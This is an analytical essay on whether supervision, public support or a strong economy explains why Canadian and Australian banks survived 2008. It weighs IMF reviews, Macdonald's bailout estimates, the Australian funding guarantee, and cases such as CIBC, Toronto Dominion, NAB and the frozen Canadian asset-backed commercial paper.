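The IMF reported that in more than a third of 120 country assessments, including some for the most advanced economies, supervisors fell short of international standards in several areas. This shows that weak supervision was common, but not that countries with better supervision had milder crises, which would require comparing each country's assessment with its losses. Viñals notes that countries with the same rules had different crises, but other causes, such as bank funding or government support, could explain the differences.

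### When supervisors hesitate

The IMF returned to the question after several banks failed in March 2023. Adrian and colleagues reviewed 60 assessments of national supervision completed between 2012 and June 2023. Countries had made steady progress on rules for capital and liquidity but much less on supervision. The most common weakness was a lack of independence. About a third of the countries had significant gaps in their systems for making banks correct problems, and supervisors in about a fifth had been slow to act.

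They found several reasons for delay. Supervisors often prefer an informal warning, which gives the bank a chance to fix the problem but can drag on. They may have to prove their case, fear a lawsuit or worry that strong action will frighten depositors. Some become too close to the banks. A bank with healthy profits and contented shareholders is also hard to challenge.

Silicon Valley Bank, a large Californian lender to technology firms, is their main example. In March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next, together nearly 85 per cent of its deposits. American supervisors had already identified several of the bank's weaknesses, but they let it decide how to fix them and did not take tougher measures when it was slow to respond.

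Supervisors had the ability to act but did not use it in time. The IMF's 2015 assessment had found the United States largely compliant with the principle on supervisors' powers. Adrian and colleagues recommend "ladders of action", which require tougher measures if a bank has not fixed a problem by a set date. APRA's ban on staying in Mandated Improvement works similarly.

This evidence is better than the praise OSFI and APRA received after 2008 because some of it came before the banks got into trouble. In 2019 the IMF criticised gaps in Swiss supervision, four years before Credit Suisse had to be sold to a rival, and in 2020 it warned that American banks were taking too long to deal with supervisors' concerns. But it found similar weaknesses in many countries whose banks did not fail, so its warnings could not have been used to predict where banks would fail.

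An earlier statistical study that Adrian and colleagues draw on found that banks tended to be less fragile in countries that gave supervisors clear powers, independence and resources. This supports the IMF's argument, though countries with strong public institutions may have stable banks for other reasons too.

### Testing for good risk management

Arjani and Paulin argue that the shocks of the 1980s and 1990s led the Canadian authorities to demand better risk management, and that this protected the banks in 2008. Their comparison of 78 banks tests part of that argument.

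Besides short-term funding, trading revenue and liquid assets separated the banks that failed or needed rescue from the rest. Of the 25 banks that earned the largest share of their revenue from trading, 20 failed or needed rescue. Liquid assets covered 98 per cent of short-term borrowing at the banks that got into trouble and 148 per cent at the others. Arjani and Paulin took all three features as signs of how well a bank managed its risks.

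Australia does not fit this interpretation well. Liquid assets covered 237 per cent of short-term borrowing at the big Canadian banks, but the big Australian banks all ranked in the bottom quarter of the sample on this measure. If liquid assets are a sign of good risk management, Australian banks managed their risks badly and still withstood the crisis.

Some of the difference between the groups may also reflect how governments chose to respond. Thirty of the 39 troubled banks are in that group because they received public capital, and some banks said their governments forced them to take it. All 17 American banks in the sample count as troubled, including JP Morgan Chase, as do all six French ones.

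Arjani and Paulin also looked separately at the 18 banks from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, the only countries with banks in both groups. The same features mostly separated the two groups there, although the evidence on trading was slightly weaker. Four of the seven British banks got into trouble even though the same regulator supervised all seven, which points to choices made by the banks. But none of the six Canadian or four Australian banks needed rescue, which suggests that something national mattered as well. It could have been supervision, the structure of the industry, the mortgage system or the economy.

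The most direct evidence on risk management comes from a study by Ellul and Yerramilli, which scored American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk managers were. Those with higher scores took less risk before the crisis and did better during it. Risk management seems to matter, but the study compares banks within one country, so it cannot show that supervisors brought about the good practices.

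Both authors worked for the Canadian authorities whose approach they praised, though they said the views were their own and acknowledged that other factors could have mattered.

### What Laker claimed for APRA

Laker was judging his own agency in his 2010 speech, so the parts that don't flatter APRA are the most credible. He ranked APRA's work before the crisis above anything it did later, and said that a supervisor cannot greatly change the course of events once a severe crisis has begun. During the worst months APRA's job was to keep the government and the Reserve Bank informed, ask banks for more data on their funding and loans, and press them to protect themselves.

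If that is right, supervisors deserve credit mainly for what they did between about 2002 and 2007. That would also make the claim harder to test, because supervision in good times leaves less of a record than supervision in an emergency.

Laker also said that APRA had fewer staff for each large, complex bank than many of its peers. Some supervisors abroad had more than 100 per institution. He preferred a small group of experienced people to "a large standing army of examiners". This may show that skill and determination matter more than numbers, or that Australian banks were easier to supervise because most of their business was ordinary lending. A team of 20 that can follow everything a bank does may be more useful than a team of 100 that cannot. If the second explanation is right, the banks' simplicity would explain much of APRA's success, and the same team might have struggled at Citigroup.

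Laker acknowledged what APRA had missed. Before the crisis it had treated the foreign owners of local firms as a source of support and did not usually examine their finances, but several sound Australian businesses got into difficulty because of their parents. Like supervisors elsewhere, it had mostly planned for one bank losing the confidence of lenders, not for global funding markets freezing. Supervisors had also learned from the crisis that, besides reviewing new products one at a time with a focus on how much capital each required, they needed to follow how fast products were growing, including those that seemed to be doing well. Structured credit had appeared to offer high returns for its risk, Laker said, because people had not understood or measured the risk properly.

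These admissions make it difficult to argue that APRA kept complex products out because it saw through them.

### Evidence that a supervisor said no

The strongest support for this view would be a record of a supervisor telling a bank to drop a particular product before it caused losses. Laker gives no such example in either speech, and Arjani and Paulin give none for OSFI. They say that the Canadian approach helped to limit exposure to riskier products such as subprime mortgages. Before the crisis, these made up at most about 5 per cent of new mortgages in Canada and over 20 per cent in the United States. But smaller lenders made many of the Canadian subprime loans, and the banks' own bad experience with property had also made them cautious.

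Supervisors did intervene before the crisis, but the interventions on record, such as APRA's capital requirements for low-doc loans and OSFI's leverage limits, mostly changed what a risk cost banks or the terms on which they could take it. They did not require a supervisor to judge that a product was too complicated to allow.

APRA's secrecy may hide stronger examples of early intervention. It does not publish its ratings, stances or action plans, and it uses its legal powers to stop firms from disclosing their ratings and stances, because bad news could start a run. A bank that dropped a product after APRA privately raised concerns would have no reason to announce it. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the ratings identified weak firms in advance, or how often a bad rating led to action.

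APRA's reputation is a poor substitute for those records. Laker cited a survey published in 2009 in which APRA's stakeholders strongly endorsed its approach, but by then the banks had survived, which made it easier to approve of their supervisor. According to the IMF paper, a good supervisor is likely to be unpopular during a boom, so a survey of Australian bankers in 2006 would have been more useful. Complaints that APRA was holding them back would have been some evidence that it was saying no.

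## The view that public support and a strong economy did the work

Laker gave the government and the Reserve Bank most of the credit for what happened after Lehman failed. Sceptics go further, arguing that banks in both countries ran short of money in late 2008, that the authorities supplied it on a huge scale, and that borrowers kept paying because the economy held up. If they are right, the banks did without public capital largely because they received other forms of help, and the supervisors' earlier work explains little.

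### Public money in Canadian banks

In February 2009 Canada's prime minister, Stephen Harper, said that his country had the only banks in the Western world that were not looking at bailouts. Macdonald (2012), in *The Big Banks' Big Secret*, set out to show how much help they had in fact received. Macdonald, an economist at a left-leaning Canadian think tank, counted three kinds:

- The Bank of Canada lent to banks, mostly through repurchase agreements that ran for one or three months. The loans peaked at C$41 billion in December 2008.
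- The US Federal Reserve made similar loans to the banks' American operations. These peaked at C$33 billion in the same month.
- The Canadian government bought insured mortgages from the banks through the Canada Mortgage and Housing Corporation (CMHC), the state-owned mortgage insurer. It had bought C$69 billion by March 2010, most of it in the first few months.

The purchases were still growing as the loans shrank, so the total peaked in March 2009 at C$114 billion, about 7 per cent of Canada's annual output. Macdonald also estimated each bank's share of the total and compared it with the bank's stock market value.

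| Bank | Peak support, C$ billion | Date of peak | Highest ratio of support to market value, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBC | 21 | March 2009 | 148 |
| Bank of Montreal | 17 | January 2009 | 118 |
| Scotiabank | 25 | January 2009 | 100 |
| Toronto Dominion | 26 | September 2009 | 69 |
| Royal Bank of Canada | 25 | March 2009 | 63 |

The banks had few other places to borrow. Zorn, Wilkins and Engert (2009), in *Bank of Canada Liquidity Actions in Response to the Financial Market Turmoil*, report that at several points banks could borrow in the markets only overnight. In the worst weeks private lenders would accept only Canadian government bonds as collateral, so banks kept those bonds for private borrowing and pledged other securities to the Bank of Canada. Government bonds typically made up less than 5 per cent of the collateral for the central bank's main loans. The Bank of Canada also agreed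 to lend against bundles of non-mortgage loans, at 60 cents for each dollar of loans. Macdonald estimated that by the end of January 2009 the two central banks supplied 54 per cent of the money that Canadian banks raised through repurchase agreements.

The Bank of Canada could borrow up to US$30 billion from the Federal Reserve to lend to Canadian banks, but it never needed to. That makes the banks look stronger than they were. Zorn and colleagues explain that the major banks had American operations that could borrow from the Federal Reserve directly, and according to Macdonald, all five of the largest did so.

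### How Macdonald built the estimate

The Federal Reserve's loans to each bank are public because journalists won a long legal battle to see them. The Bank of Canada and CMHC published only totals and refused requests for each bank's figures. Macdonald therefore had to use the banks' own accounts and the balance sheets that OSFI publishes to work out who had received the Canadian money.

Macdonald estimated the mortgage purchases by looking for unusually high sales by the banks. CIBC normally sold about C$375 million of newly securitised mortgages a quarter. In the first quarters of the programme it sold almost C$3 billion and then more than C$6 billion, and Macdonald attributed the excess to purchases by CMHC. The same method applied to all the banks gives C$64 billion, close to the C$69 billion that CMHC reported.

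The method worked less well for the Bank of Canada's loans. CIBC's borrowing against securities in Canadian dollars averaged C$22 billion in the six months before the autumn of 2008 and reached almost C$40 billion in November. Attributing the whole increase to the Bank of Canada would give nearly C$18 billion, but that approach produced totals larger than the Bank said it had lent. No bank could take more than a quarter of the money on offer, so Macdonald applied that limit and scaled the November results to the published total, which reduced the estimate for CIBC to C$7.6 billion.

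From January 2009 even this was impossible, because OSFI stopped reporting foreign-currency borrowing separately. Macdonald assumed that each bank kept its average share from late 2008, except that Toronto Dominion took nothing for much of the year, and called the result very approximate. All the ratios in the table date from February or March 2009, so they depend on this weaker method. Scotiabank's support equalled its market value for a single day, and a small error would undo that finding. The finding for CIBC would hold even if its support had been overestimated by up to about a third. The C$114 billion total is much more reliable, because it uses figures that the lenders released.

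### Loans, purchases and subsidies

Canadian officials and bankers did not deny that the banks had received the money. In Global News' *Canada's big banks received $114 billion in 'bailouts'*, a finance ministry spokesman replied that the government had extended credit at competitive rates and the banks had paid interest on it. The bankers' association said the money was meant to keep credit flowing and the banks had not been in danger of bankruptcy. A reply to Macdonald in HuffPost adds that banks used only 55 per cent of the mortgage programme, and that CMHC expected the programme to earn the government about C$2.5 billion.

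Macdonald agrees that the banks had repaid all the loans by July 2010, but calls the mortgage purchases a straight cash infusion because the banks never had to return the money. The banks did give up the mortgages in exchange, and a bank that sells C$100 of mortgages for C$100 has more cash but the same capital. The government had already insured many of these mortgages, so it took on little new risk by buying them, and it got the money back as homeowners repaid. Macdonald also likens the programme to the American rescue fund, but that fund added to banks' capital.

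Macdonald describes the C$114 billion as a subsidy of C$3,400 for every Canadian. A loan is a subsidy only to the extent that the borrower pays less than a private lender would charge. If a bank borrows C$20 billion for a year at 2 per cent when the market rate is 3 per cent, the subsidy is C$200 million. Sceptics reasonably reply that for some weeks no private lender was offering such loans at any interest rate, so there was no market rate for comparison.

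Comparing support with market value is more misleading, because the ratio mostly reflected investors' fear. Suppose a bank worth C$30 billion borrows C$18 billion from the central bank, or 60 per cent of its value. If its share price then halves, the same loan is 120 per cent of its value, although the bank has borrowed no more and lost nothing on its own lending. By January 2009 shares in the five big Canadian banks had fallen by 42 to 54 per cent. Macdonald calls banks with ratios above 100 per cent "underwater", but the term normally describes a bank that owes more than it owns. The five banks together earned C$27 billion over the seven quarters in which they drew on support, and only CIBC and Royal Bank of Canada lost money in any quarter.

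The banks' heavy use of the mortgage programme still suggests that they needed cash, because they did not always use it so heavily. When the government revived the programme in 2020 and offered to buy up to C$150 billion of mortgages, banks and other lenders sold it just over C$5.8 billion, according to CMHC's *Insured Mortgage Purchase Program (IMPP)*.

Totals of public support leave out the benefit a bank gets when lenders expect the government to rescue it. In January 2009 Edmund Clark, the head of Toronto Dominion, asked investors how likely it was that the bank would not get a bailout if it "did something stupid". An official said publicly that Clark was wrong. But if lenders believed Clark, that expectation was helping the bank borrow without the government spending anything.

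### How badly Canadian banks wanted cash

Allen, Hortaçsu and Kastl (2011), in *Analyzing Default Risk and Liquidity Demand during a Financial Crisis*, measured the shortage using the Bank of Canada's loan auctions, in which each bank bid an interest rate. A bank that could borrow easily elsewhere had no reason to bid much above the market's expected overnight rate, while a desperate one would bid well above it. Bidders try to pay less than a loan is worth to them, so the economists estimated each bank's willingness to pay from the pattern of bids.

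Before September 2008 the banks bid at or very near the expected overnight rate. In October some bid up to 1.4 percentage points above it for a one-month loan, even though they could borrow overnight from the Bank of Canada at a premium of half a point. They evidently worried that they could not keep renewing overnight loans. By mid-November their bids had returned to normal. *Crisis Management in Canada* (2021), the journal version published a decade later, again describes the increase as short-lived.

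The money auctioned peaked at 2 per cent of bank assets in Canada, compared with about 7 per cent in the United States and 5 per cent in the euro area. The Canadian figure excludes the mortgage purchases and the Federal Reserve's loans. Macdonald's total would be roughly 4 per cent of bank assets, though the foreign figures may also exclude other help.

The calm after mid-November cannot show that the banks would have managed alone. By then the Bank of Canada was offering up to C$12 billion at a time, compared with C$1 billion or C$2 billion earlier in the year, and the government had begun buying mortgages. Allen and colleagues suggest that these measures may have left banks with more cash than they needed. The calm of early 2008 is better evidence that the banks could manage alone, because the auctions were still small and the banks could apparently find money elsewhere. Canadian banks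 seem to have needed little help before Lehman failed, but they needed a lot for about two months afterwards.

### The Australian guarantee

Australian banks depended more on wholesale funding than Canadian ones, and their funding shortage was clearer. In the year to August 2008 they raised an average of A$6.5 billion a month by selling long-term bonds abroad. Between Lehman's failure on 15 September and the government's announcement of a guarantee on 12 October, they raised A$0.2 billion, according to a joint submission by the RBA and APRA to a Senate inquiry. They relied instead on short-term borrowing and cash from the Reserve Bank's market operations. Some institutions also lost deposits in early October. The Australian Treasury's *Guarantee Scheme for Large Deposits and Wholesale Funding*, a review of the scheme, describes "acute funding pressure" that extended to the major banks.

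Other governments had made the problem worse by guaranteeing their own banks' debts. Ireland did so in September and others followed, so investors could choose between foreign banks with a government guarantee and Australian banks without one. Even a sound bank would have struggled to borrow in that position.

The government guaranteed deposits of up to A$1 million without charge. For larger deposits and for wholesale debt of up to five years, a bank could buy a guarantee for an annual fee that depended on its credit rating:

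| Credit rating | Annual fee, % of the amount guaranteed |
|---|---|
| AA− and above | 0.7 |
| A− to A+ | 1.0 |
| BBB+ and below, or unrated | 1.5 |

A major bank that borrowed A$1 billion for five years under the government guarantee would pay a fee of A$7 million a year, and its bonds would carry the government's AAA rating. The fee was meant to look cheap during a crisis but expensive afterwards, so that banks would choose to stop using the guarantee.

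Bond sales rose quickly under the guarantee. *The Australian Government Guarantee Scheme* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 2016) reports that banks and similar institutions sold A$2 billion of bonds in the three months before the scheme opened on 28 November, and A$73 billion in the next three months, of which A$70 billion was guaranteed. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because few investors would have bought an ordinary bond after the scheme was announced on 12 October, when a guaranteed one was weeks away. At its largest, the scheme covered A$170 billion, or 7.5 per cent of these institutions' liabilities. The four major banks were the biggest users, but smaller Australian-owned banks relied on it more. In March 2010 it covered 42 per cent of the smaller banks' wholesale funding, compared with 14 per cent at the majors.

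Australian banks sold more government-guaranteed bonds, relative to the size of the banking system, than banks in any of the other 16 countries that the Reserve Bank compared. The bonds came to 6 per cent of Australian banking assets, against 2.5 per cent in the United States and 1.8 per cent in Britain. This counts against the claim that Australian banks came through the crisis without public support.

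The low price explains part of the amount guaranteed in Australia. The fee for highly rated banks was the lowest of the ten countries listed, and on five-year bonds the guarantee always saved these banks more than it cost. Canada offered a guarantee at a minimum of 1.1 per cent, and the Financial Stability Board's 2012 review found that no Canadian institution had needed one. The Australian government also set no limit on the total and did not ask banks to show that they needed help. Its Treasury later thought the government could have asked for this, though banks that showed a need might have looked weak. The amount guaranteed therefore includes borrowing by banks that found the offer attractive but would not have been in trouble without it.

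No lender ever claimed on the guarantee, and the Australian government collected about A$4.5 billion in fees. The lack of claims suggests that the banks were sound, because a guarantee on insolvent banks usually ends in claims or in a rescue by other means. The scheme was still risky. The guaranteed bonds came to 54 per cent of a year's public-sector revenue, compared with 14 per cent in the United States, so a wave of bank failures would have been a disaster for the budget.

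Mortgage trusts, which pooled savings to lend on property, were outside the guarantee, and their experience gives a rough idea of what the banks escaped. Investors pulled money out, and most of the large trusts froze withdrawals in October 2008. This is weak evidence, because the outflow had begun months earlier and the guarantee itself may have drawn savers away.

### Stimulus, the currency and Chinese demand

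Funding support could keep Australia's banks open, but they still needed borrowers to repay their loans, and that depended on people keeping their jobs. In its 2011 review, the FSB attributed the financial system's resilience largely to the resilience of the economy, particularly the mildness of the downturn. It concluded that sound economic policy matters as much as strong supervision to the health of a financial system.

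The review gives several reasons why the downturn was mild. The government had run surpluses for most of the previous decade and had more financial assets than debt, so it could afford to spend. Tax receipts fell and benefit payments rose automatically as the economy slowed, and the government added a budget stimulus. The Reserve Bank cut interest rates. A household that owes A$250,000 on a variable-rate mortgage saves A$7,500 a year if its rate falls by three points, which may be enough to keep up payments after one partner's hours are cut. Rate cuts reached Canadian households more slowly, since most had fixed their rates for five years.

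The Australian dollar also fell sharply at first. Australia sells much of its iron ore and coal in American dollars, so exporters earned more at home. If the currency falls from 90 US cents to 65, US$100 of ore brings in A$154 instead of A$111. The banks' hedging kept the fall from raising the Australian-dollar value of their foreign debts, and the FSB credits APRA's requirement that they manage this risk. So a supervisor's rule was part of the reason the weaker currency could cushion the economy without breaking the banks.

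Demand from Asia, especially China, mattered too. Commodity prices fell in late 2008 but recovered, and mining companies then invested heavily. Neither the banks nor APRA caused any of this.

Australian law also helped the banks. A borrower who defaults still owes whatever the sale of the house does not cover, which gives people a strong reason to keep paying. The FSB also noted that house prices had stopped rising rapidly by late 2003, so households had several years to adjust before the crisis.

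A strong economy may explain a good part of Australia's record, but it explains Canada's much less well. Canadian output fell by 2.8 per cent in 2009, and the Congressional Research Service compared the damage to that in the United States and Europe. Yet the big Canadian banks stayed profitable in almost every quarter, so they must have had some other protection.

### The banks without the support

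Canadian and Australian banks were clearly short of cash in October 2008. They might soon have run short of capital too, depending on how much they would have lost by selling assets in a hurry.

If Canadian banks had received none of the C$114 billion and had instead raised it by selling assets at three-quarters of their value, they would have had to sell C$152 billion and would have lost C$38 billion. The six largest had assets of C$2,605 billion in early 2010, so with capital of about 5 per cent of assets they would have had about C$130 billion to absorb the loss. They would have survived, though badly weakened. Their losses would have used up all their capital only if they had needed to raise about C$390 billion in this way, which is more than half of the funding that came from neither depositors nor shareholders.

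The same calculation is more worrying for Australia. Losing funding equal to 7.5 per cent of liabilities would have cost the banks about 2.5 per cent of their assets, or half their capital. They also had far more wholesale debt that lenders could refuse to renew. The assumed discount is probably too harsh for insured mortgages, but withdrawals usually continue once a run starts, so the banks could have lost more funding than this.

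The sceptics' case is weaker on why Canada and Australia differed from other countries. American and British banks also received central bank loans and government guarantees, and many still needed public capital. Such support does not help for long if a bank's assets are bad, and plain lending, the rules and the supervisors arguably all deserve some credit for the good assets of Canadian and Australian banks.

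The banks' success in raising private capital does not prove that they could have coped alone, either. Australian banks increased their Tier 1 capital from around 7.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2007 to almost 9.5 per cent in 2010, mostly by selling shares and keeping profits. But they did much of this while the guarantee was in force, and investors may have bought shares because they believed the government would not let the banks fail.

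The banks could also have stopped making new loans as customers repaid old ones, instead of selling assets. That would have protected each bank's cash but hurt firms and home buyers across the country. Unemployment would have risen, house prices would probably have fallen, and some loans that were sound in October 2008 would have gone bad by 2010.

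## Where complex products did get in

Canada's large banks had the same supervisor, rules, mortgage market and access to public support in 2008, but CIBC lost billions on American structured credit while Toronto Dominion lost almost nothing. Complex products also reached a big Australian bank, Canadian savers and Australian local councils. These cases help settle whether the supervisors understood complex finance or mostly did not need to.

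### The paper that froze in Canada

Asset-backed commercial paper is short-term debt that pays for longer-lasting assets. Suppose a separate company holds C$100 million of five-year car loans and pays for them by selling 90-day paper. Every 90 days it must sell new paper to repay the old. It arranges a credit line with a bank in advance so that it can borrow the C$100 million if investors stop buying.

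According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2008), the transcript of a June hearing, companies set up by banks had about C$80 billion of this paper outstanding in August 2007. Companies set up by other firms such as Coventree had about C$35 billion.

In most countries, a company could draw on its credit line in a wide range of circumstances. Most Canadian lines, including all those behind the C$35 billion, paid out only if the whole Canadian market for such paper was disrupted, not if investors had lost trust in one company's assets. DBRS, a Canadian rating agency, rated the paper highly on these terms, but the larger international agencies would not. One rating was enough because provincial rules let firms sell short-term debt without a prospectus if an approved agency had rated it.

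Julie Dickson, OSFI's superintendent, told the committee that the banks' own companies tended to hold ordinary assets, while the other companies were "much more complex and aggressive". Only C$3 billion of the C$33 billion that investors later agreed to restructure was backed solely by traditional assets such as car loans and credit card debts, according to Mondaq's *A Tentative Deal for Restructuring Canadian ABCP*. Many of the companies had also signed derivative contracts with banks, which ranked ahead of the investors. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, said in testimony published on openparliament.ca that sellers had not fully disclosed this.

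Carney said that the Bank of Canada had twice drawn attention to the weakness of the credit lines and that the market had largely ignored it. In January 2007, DBRS began to require stronger lines for new deals based on CDOs, and sales of such deals fell sharply, according to Mondaq's *Asset Securitization Recent Developments of Importance*. The change did not help people who already held the older paper.

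In mid-August 2007, as American subprime mortgages went bad, investors stopped buying Canadian asset-backed commercial paper. Canadian banks supported the paper issued by companies they had set up themselves, although they had no legal duty to. Foreign banks had supplied about 90 per cent of the credit lines for the rest of the paper, and they mostly declined to lend.

### How investors and banks restructured it

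On 16 August the main investors and the foreign banks signed the Montreal Accord, agreeing to a standstill while they negotiated. The alternative was a rushed sale of the assets, with heavy losses. In December a committee of investors announced a plan to exchange the short-term paper for notes that would mature when the assets behind them did. Investors who had expected their money back in three months would wait years for it, but nobody would have to sell in a rush.

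About 1,800 individuals held some of the Canadian asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP). *Retail investors hold key to Canadian ABCP restructuring* explains that the restructuring plan could not pass without them because each investor had an equal vote. An Ontario court approved the plan on 5 June 2008.

Eleven days later Tiff Macklem, then a finance ministry official, told MPs that the restructuring had used no public money or government guarantees. Brzezinski (2009) reports in *Canada's ABCP Crisis* that market conditions later forced the committee to ask the federal and provincial governments for financial help. By then the plan covered C$32 billion, and the finance minister did not expect it to need the money the governments had promised, according to GlobalCapital's *Can. Backstop Funding May Not Be Needed, Says Finance Minister*.

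### What OSFI said about its remit

Dickson told the MPs that her job was to protect bank depositors and that provincial securities commissions protected investors. Very few of the institutions OSFI supervised held much of the frozen paper, and the private pension plans it oversaw held almost none. When an MP asked whether she had sounded the alarm, she replied that there was no alarm to sound because the market had been working for 17 years.

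She was right about the law, but the boundary was less clear in practice. Dealers sold most of the paper, and the largest dealers belonged to banks. National Bank Financial, the brokerage arm of Canada's sixth-largest bank, was one sponsor of the frozen companies. OSFI supervised each bank and its dealer as one group, so at least some of the trouble began inside a group it oversaw.

Several MPs also suspected that OSFI's capital rules had encouraged the weak credit lines. International rules had once required no capital against any credit line of less than a year. In 2004 Canadian and American regulators began requiring capital against the stronger lines because they exposed banks to more risk. The weaker lines still required no capital in Canada, which made them more attractive to banks. Dickson answered that OSFI's rules did not apply to the foreign banks behind most of the frozen paper,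 and that the same Canadian banks offered stronger lines in the United States because investors there insisted on them. Her answer works well for the C$35 billion but less well for the C$80 billion, where Canadian banks did use the weak lines.

The freeze also exposed a mistake in OSFI's own rules, which required no capital against those lines because, in theory, investors had taken over the risk. When the banks stepped in to support their companies, they showed that they had kept it. Dickson said regulators everywhere had believed the theory, and that OSFI would now require capital against any such line. The C$80 billion came to about 3 per cent of what the six largest banks held in early 2010. If the assets behind it had been as poor as those in some American vehicles, the banks would have taken the losses with no capital set aside for them, but the assets were mostly ordinary.

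One MP asked whether anyone at OSFI had worked out who would be paid first if one of these securities failed, since Edmund Clark, the head of Toronto Dominion, had said that he did not understand it. Dickson described joint studies by regulators and visits to ask banks whether their staff understood the risks, but she also said that "it's the institutions that have to say whether they're understanding it". OSFI's role was to set the capital, with more for complex products, and to remind boards that they were responsible, which did not limit banks to what OSFI itself understood.

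### CIBC's insured mortgages

CIBC understood its American position so poorly that the insured part did more damage than the uninsured part. In early 2008 it had US$1.59 billion of uninsured exposure to subprime mortgages and another US$7.9 billion that specialist insurers had promised to cover, according to Investment Executive (2008). The bank told shareholders it was more worried about the insured part.

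Suppose a bank holds a CDO with a face value of $100 and has insured it in full. If the CDO falls to $30, the insurer owes $70. But the insurer has sold the same protection to many other banks, and they all claim at once. If it can pay only half, the bank loses $35 on a position it had reported as safe. By late February 2008, CIBC had set aside US$2.8 billion in case its insurers could not pay.

CIBC's losses grew through the year. CIBC (2008) reported that its investment bank lost C$2.2 billion in the quarter to January. The bank took a C$2.48 billion charge on structured credit in the second quarter, and reported structured credit losses of C$7.2 billion before tax for the year to October. The rating agency Moody's put the losses at C$8.2 billion, including losses that accounting changes had kept out of the bank's reported income, according to Investment Executive's *Moody's affirms CIBC's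 ratings, maintains negative outlook*.

CIBC as a whole lost about C$2 billion, and its return on equity was −19.4 per cent, according to its *Financial Highlights 2008* (2008). These figures imply ordinary shareholders' equity of about C$11 billion, so the structured credit losses were roughly two-thirds of that before tax relief and other profits. Profits from Canadian branches absorbed much of the losses. CIBC also increased its number of shares by 14 per cent and ended the year with a Tier 1 ratio of 10.5 per cent, higher than the year before.

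OSFI had some warning about CIBC, which had already paid large legal penalties over Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. McKeown (2017), in *An Overview of the Canadian Banking System*, attributes the bank's later retreat from the United States to those penalties and its trading losses of 2007–09.

### Toronto Dominion's withdrawal

Toronto Dominion had been one of the ten largest dealers in credit derivatives in the world, according to IR Impact's *Outgoing TD Bank CEO Ed Clark on being an investor favorite* (2014). The bank left the structured products business in 2005. In *Testimony of W Edmund Clark* (2009), Clark told American senators that the bank was "not comfortable with the associated risks". He said Canadian banks had written down about C$18 billion since the crisis began, and his own bank almost nothing.

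American Banker's *Lifetime Achievement Honoree* explains more fully that Clark believed few people could understand such complicated products and saw too much danger in staying in the business. He treated the difficulty of understanding the products as reason enough to get out, so he did not need to know what they were worth or foresee a crash in American housing. The withdrawal was expensive, and many investors disliked it.

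This account comes from interviews that Clark gave after events had proved him right, so the evidence from 2005 matters more. In an internal memo that April, the bank told staff it would reduce its "less profitable and more complex activities", as GlobalCapital's *TD Set To Cutback Exotics* reported. Complexity was therefore one of the reasons for the withdrawal from the start, but so was low profitability. The withdrawal was also only partial at first. The bank closed its exotic derivatives business and limited structured credit for clients to Canada, but it planned to keep trading structured credit with its own money.

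The bank had also suffered heavy loan losses in 2002, the year Clark took over, which may have made its directors more willing to let him give up a risky business.

### What the two banks' results imply

CIBC and Toronto Dominion differed in what their managers chose to do, but most of the explanations for Canada's success apply equally to both banks. Both were protected from takeover, lent to the same households and relied on deposits to almost the same degree. Toronto Dominion had somewhat more capital, but capital absorbs losses and does not stop a bank from buying CDOs.

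When Clark testified, he praised OSFI for wanting to know that banks understood their risks, but he described Toronto Dominion's withdrawal from the business as the bank's own strategic decision. This doesn't prove that OSFI had no part in it, because a chief executive has an interest in taking the credit. But if OSFI did press Toronto Dominion in private to leave, it is hard to see why it did not press CIBC, which had the larger problem.

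Two banks are a small sample, and these two are the extremes. If CIBC's C$7.2 billion is part of Clark's total of C$18 billion, the other banks together wrote down more than C$10 billion. Structured credit had therefore reached other Canadian banks, though none lost as much of its shareholders' money as CIBC did.

The structure of the industry and the capital rules kept a serious management failure at CIBC from becoming a bank failure. Clark pointed out that the big dealers belonged to banks with large retail profits, which could absorb a dealer's losses. A standalone investment bank that lost two-thirds of its capital in a year would probably have failed.

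### National Australia Bank's CDOs

National Australia Bank (NAB), one of the four pillars, held ten CDOs containing American mortgages in off-balance-sheet vehicles that belonged to its investment banking arm. On 9 May 2008 it set aside A$181 million against them and told investors that this would protect it from whatever might follow. On 25 July it set aside another A$830 million. Its shares fell 13.5 per cent that day, according to *Settlement of class action*, a page by Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that sued the bank on behalf of shareholders.

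By then NAB had written off almost 90 per cent of the portfolio. Either its managers had misjudged the CDOs in May or they had been slow to disclose what they knew. The shareholders alleged that NAB should have known of large losses by January. NAB settled in 2012 for about A$115 million, including interest and costs (RNZ, *NAB to settle legal action by investors*, 2012), so no court ruled on the allegation.

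The loss was embarrassing but small for a bank of that size. National Australia Bank's *2008 Full Year Results* (2008) records a net profit of A$4.5 billion after the charge, 0.9 per cent less than the year before. The CDOs had a face value of US$1.1 billion, while the bank's loans averaged A$361 billion.

| | Toronto Dominion | CIBC | NAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | OSFI | OSFI | APRA |
| American mortgage exposure, early 2008 | Very little | About US$9.5 billion, mostly insured | About US$1.1 billion |
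| Structured credit losses, 2008 | Almost none | C$7.2 billion | A$1.0 billion |
| Losses as a share of shareholders' equity | Close to zero | About two-thirds | About 4 per cent |
| Result for the year | Profit | Loss | Profit |

Like NAB, ANZ announced large write-downs linked to American mortgages in July 2008, according to *Australian banks hike provisions*.

### What sellers offered to Australian councils

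Australian local councils invest ratepayers' money until they need to spend it. From about 2003, dealers sold them CDOs and similar products with high credit ratings and better returns than a bank deposit. Courts examined how this happened in two cases in 2012.

In one of them, 13 councils in New South Wales had bought a product that the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented in 2006. Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, agreed that it was "grotesquely complicated". It was a bet on the cost of insuring the debts of large companies against default. The product made money if that cost rose and then fell back to normal, and lost money if it rose and stayed high. The bet was 15 times the size of the investment, so a council that put in A$1 million was insuring A$15 million of debt, and a 6 per cent fall in the value of that position would cost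 it A$900,000. At that point the product closed and returned what was left.

The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave the product its top rating, AAA. To earn that rating, a product had to fail in fewer than 0.728 per cent of the outcomes that a computer model simulated. The result depended heavily on how much the cost of insurance was expected to swing. ABN Amro told S&P that these swings had historically been 15 per cent, when the true figure was about 28 per cent, and S&P did not check. S&P also assumed that the cost of insurance would stay at its low level for one year. If it had assumed two years, the product would not have been rated AAA.

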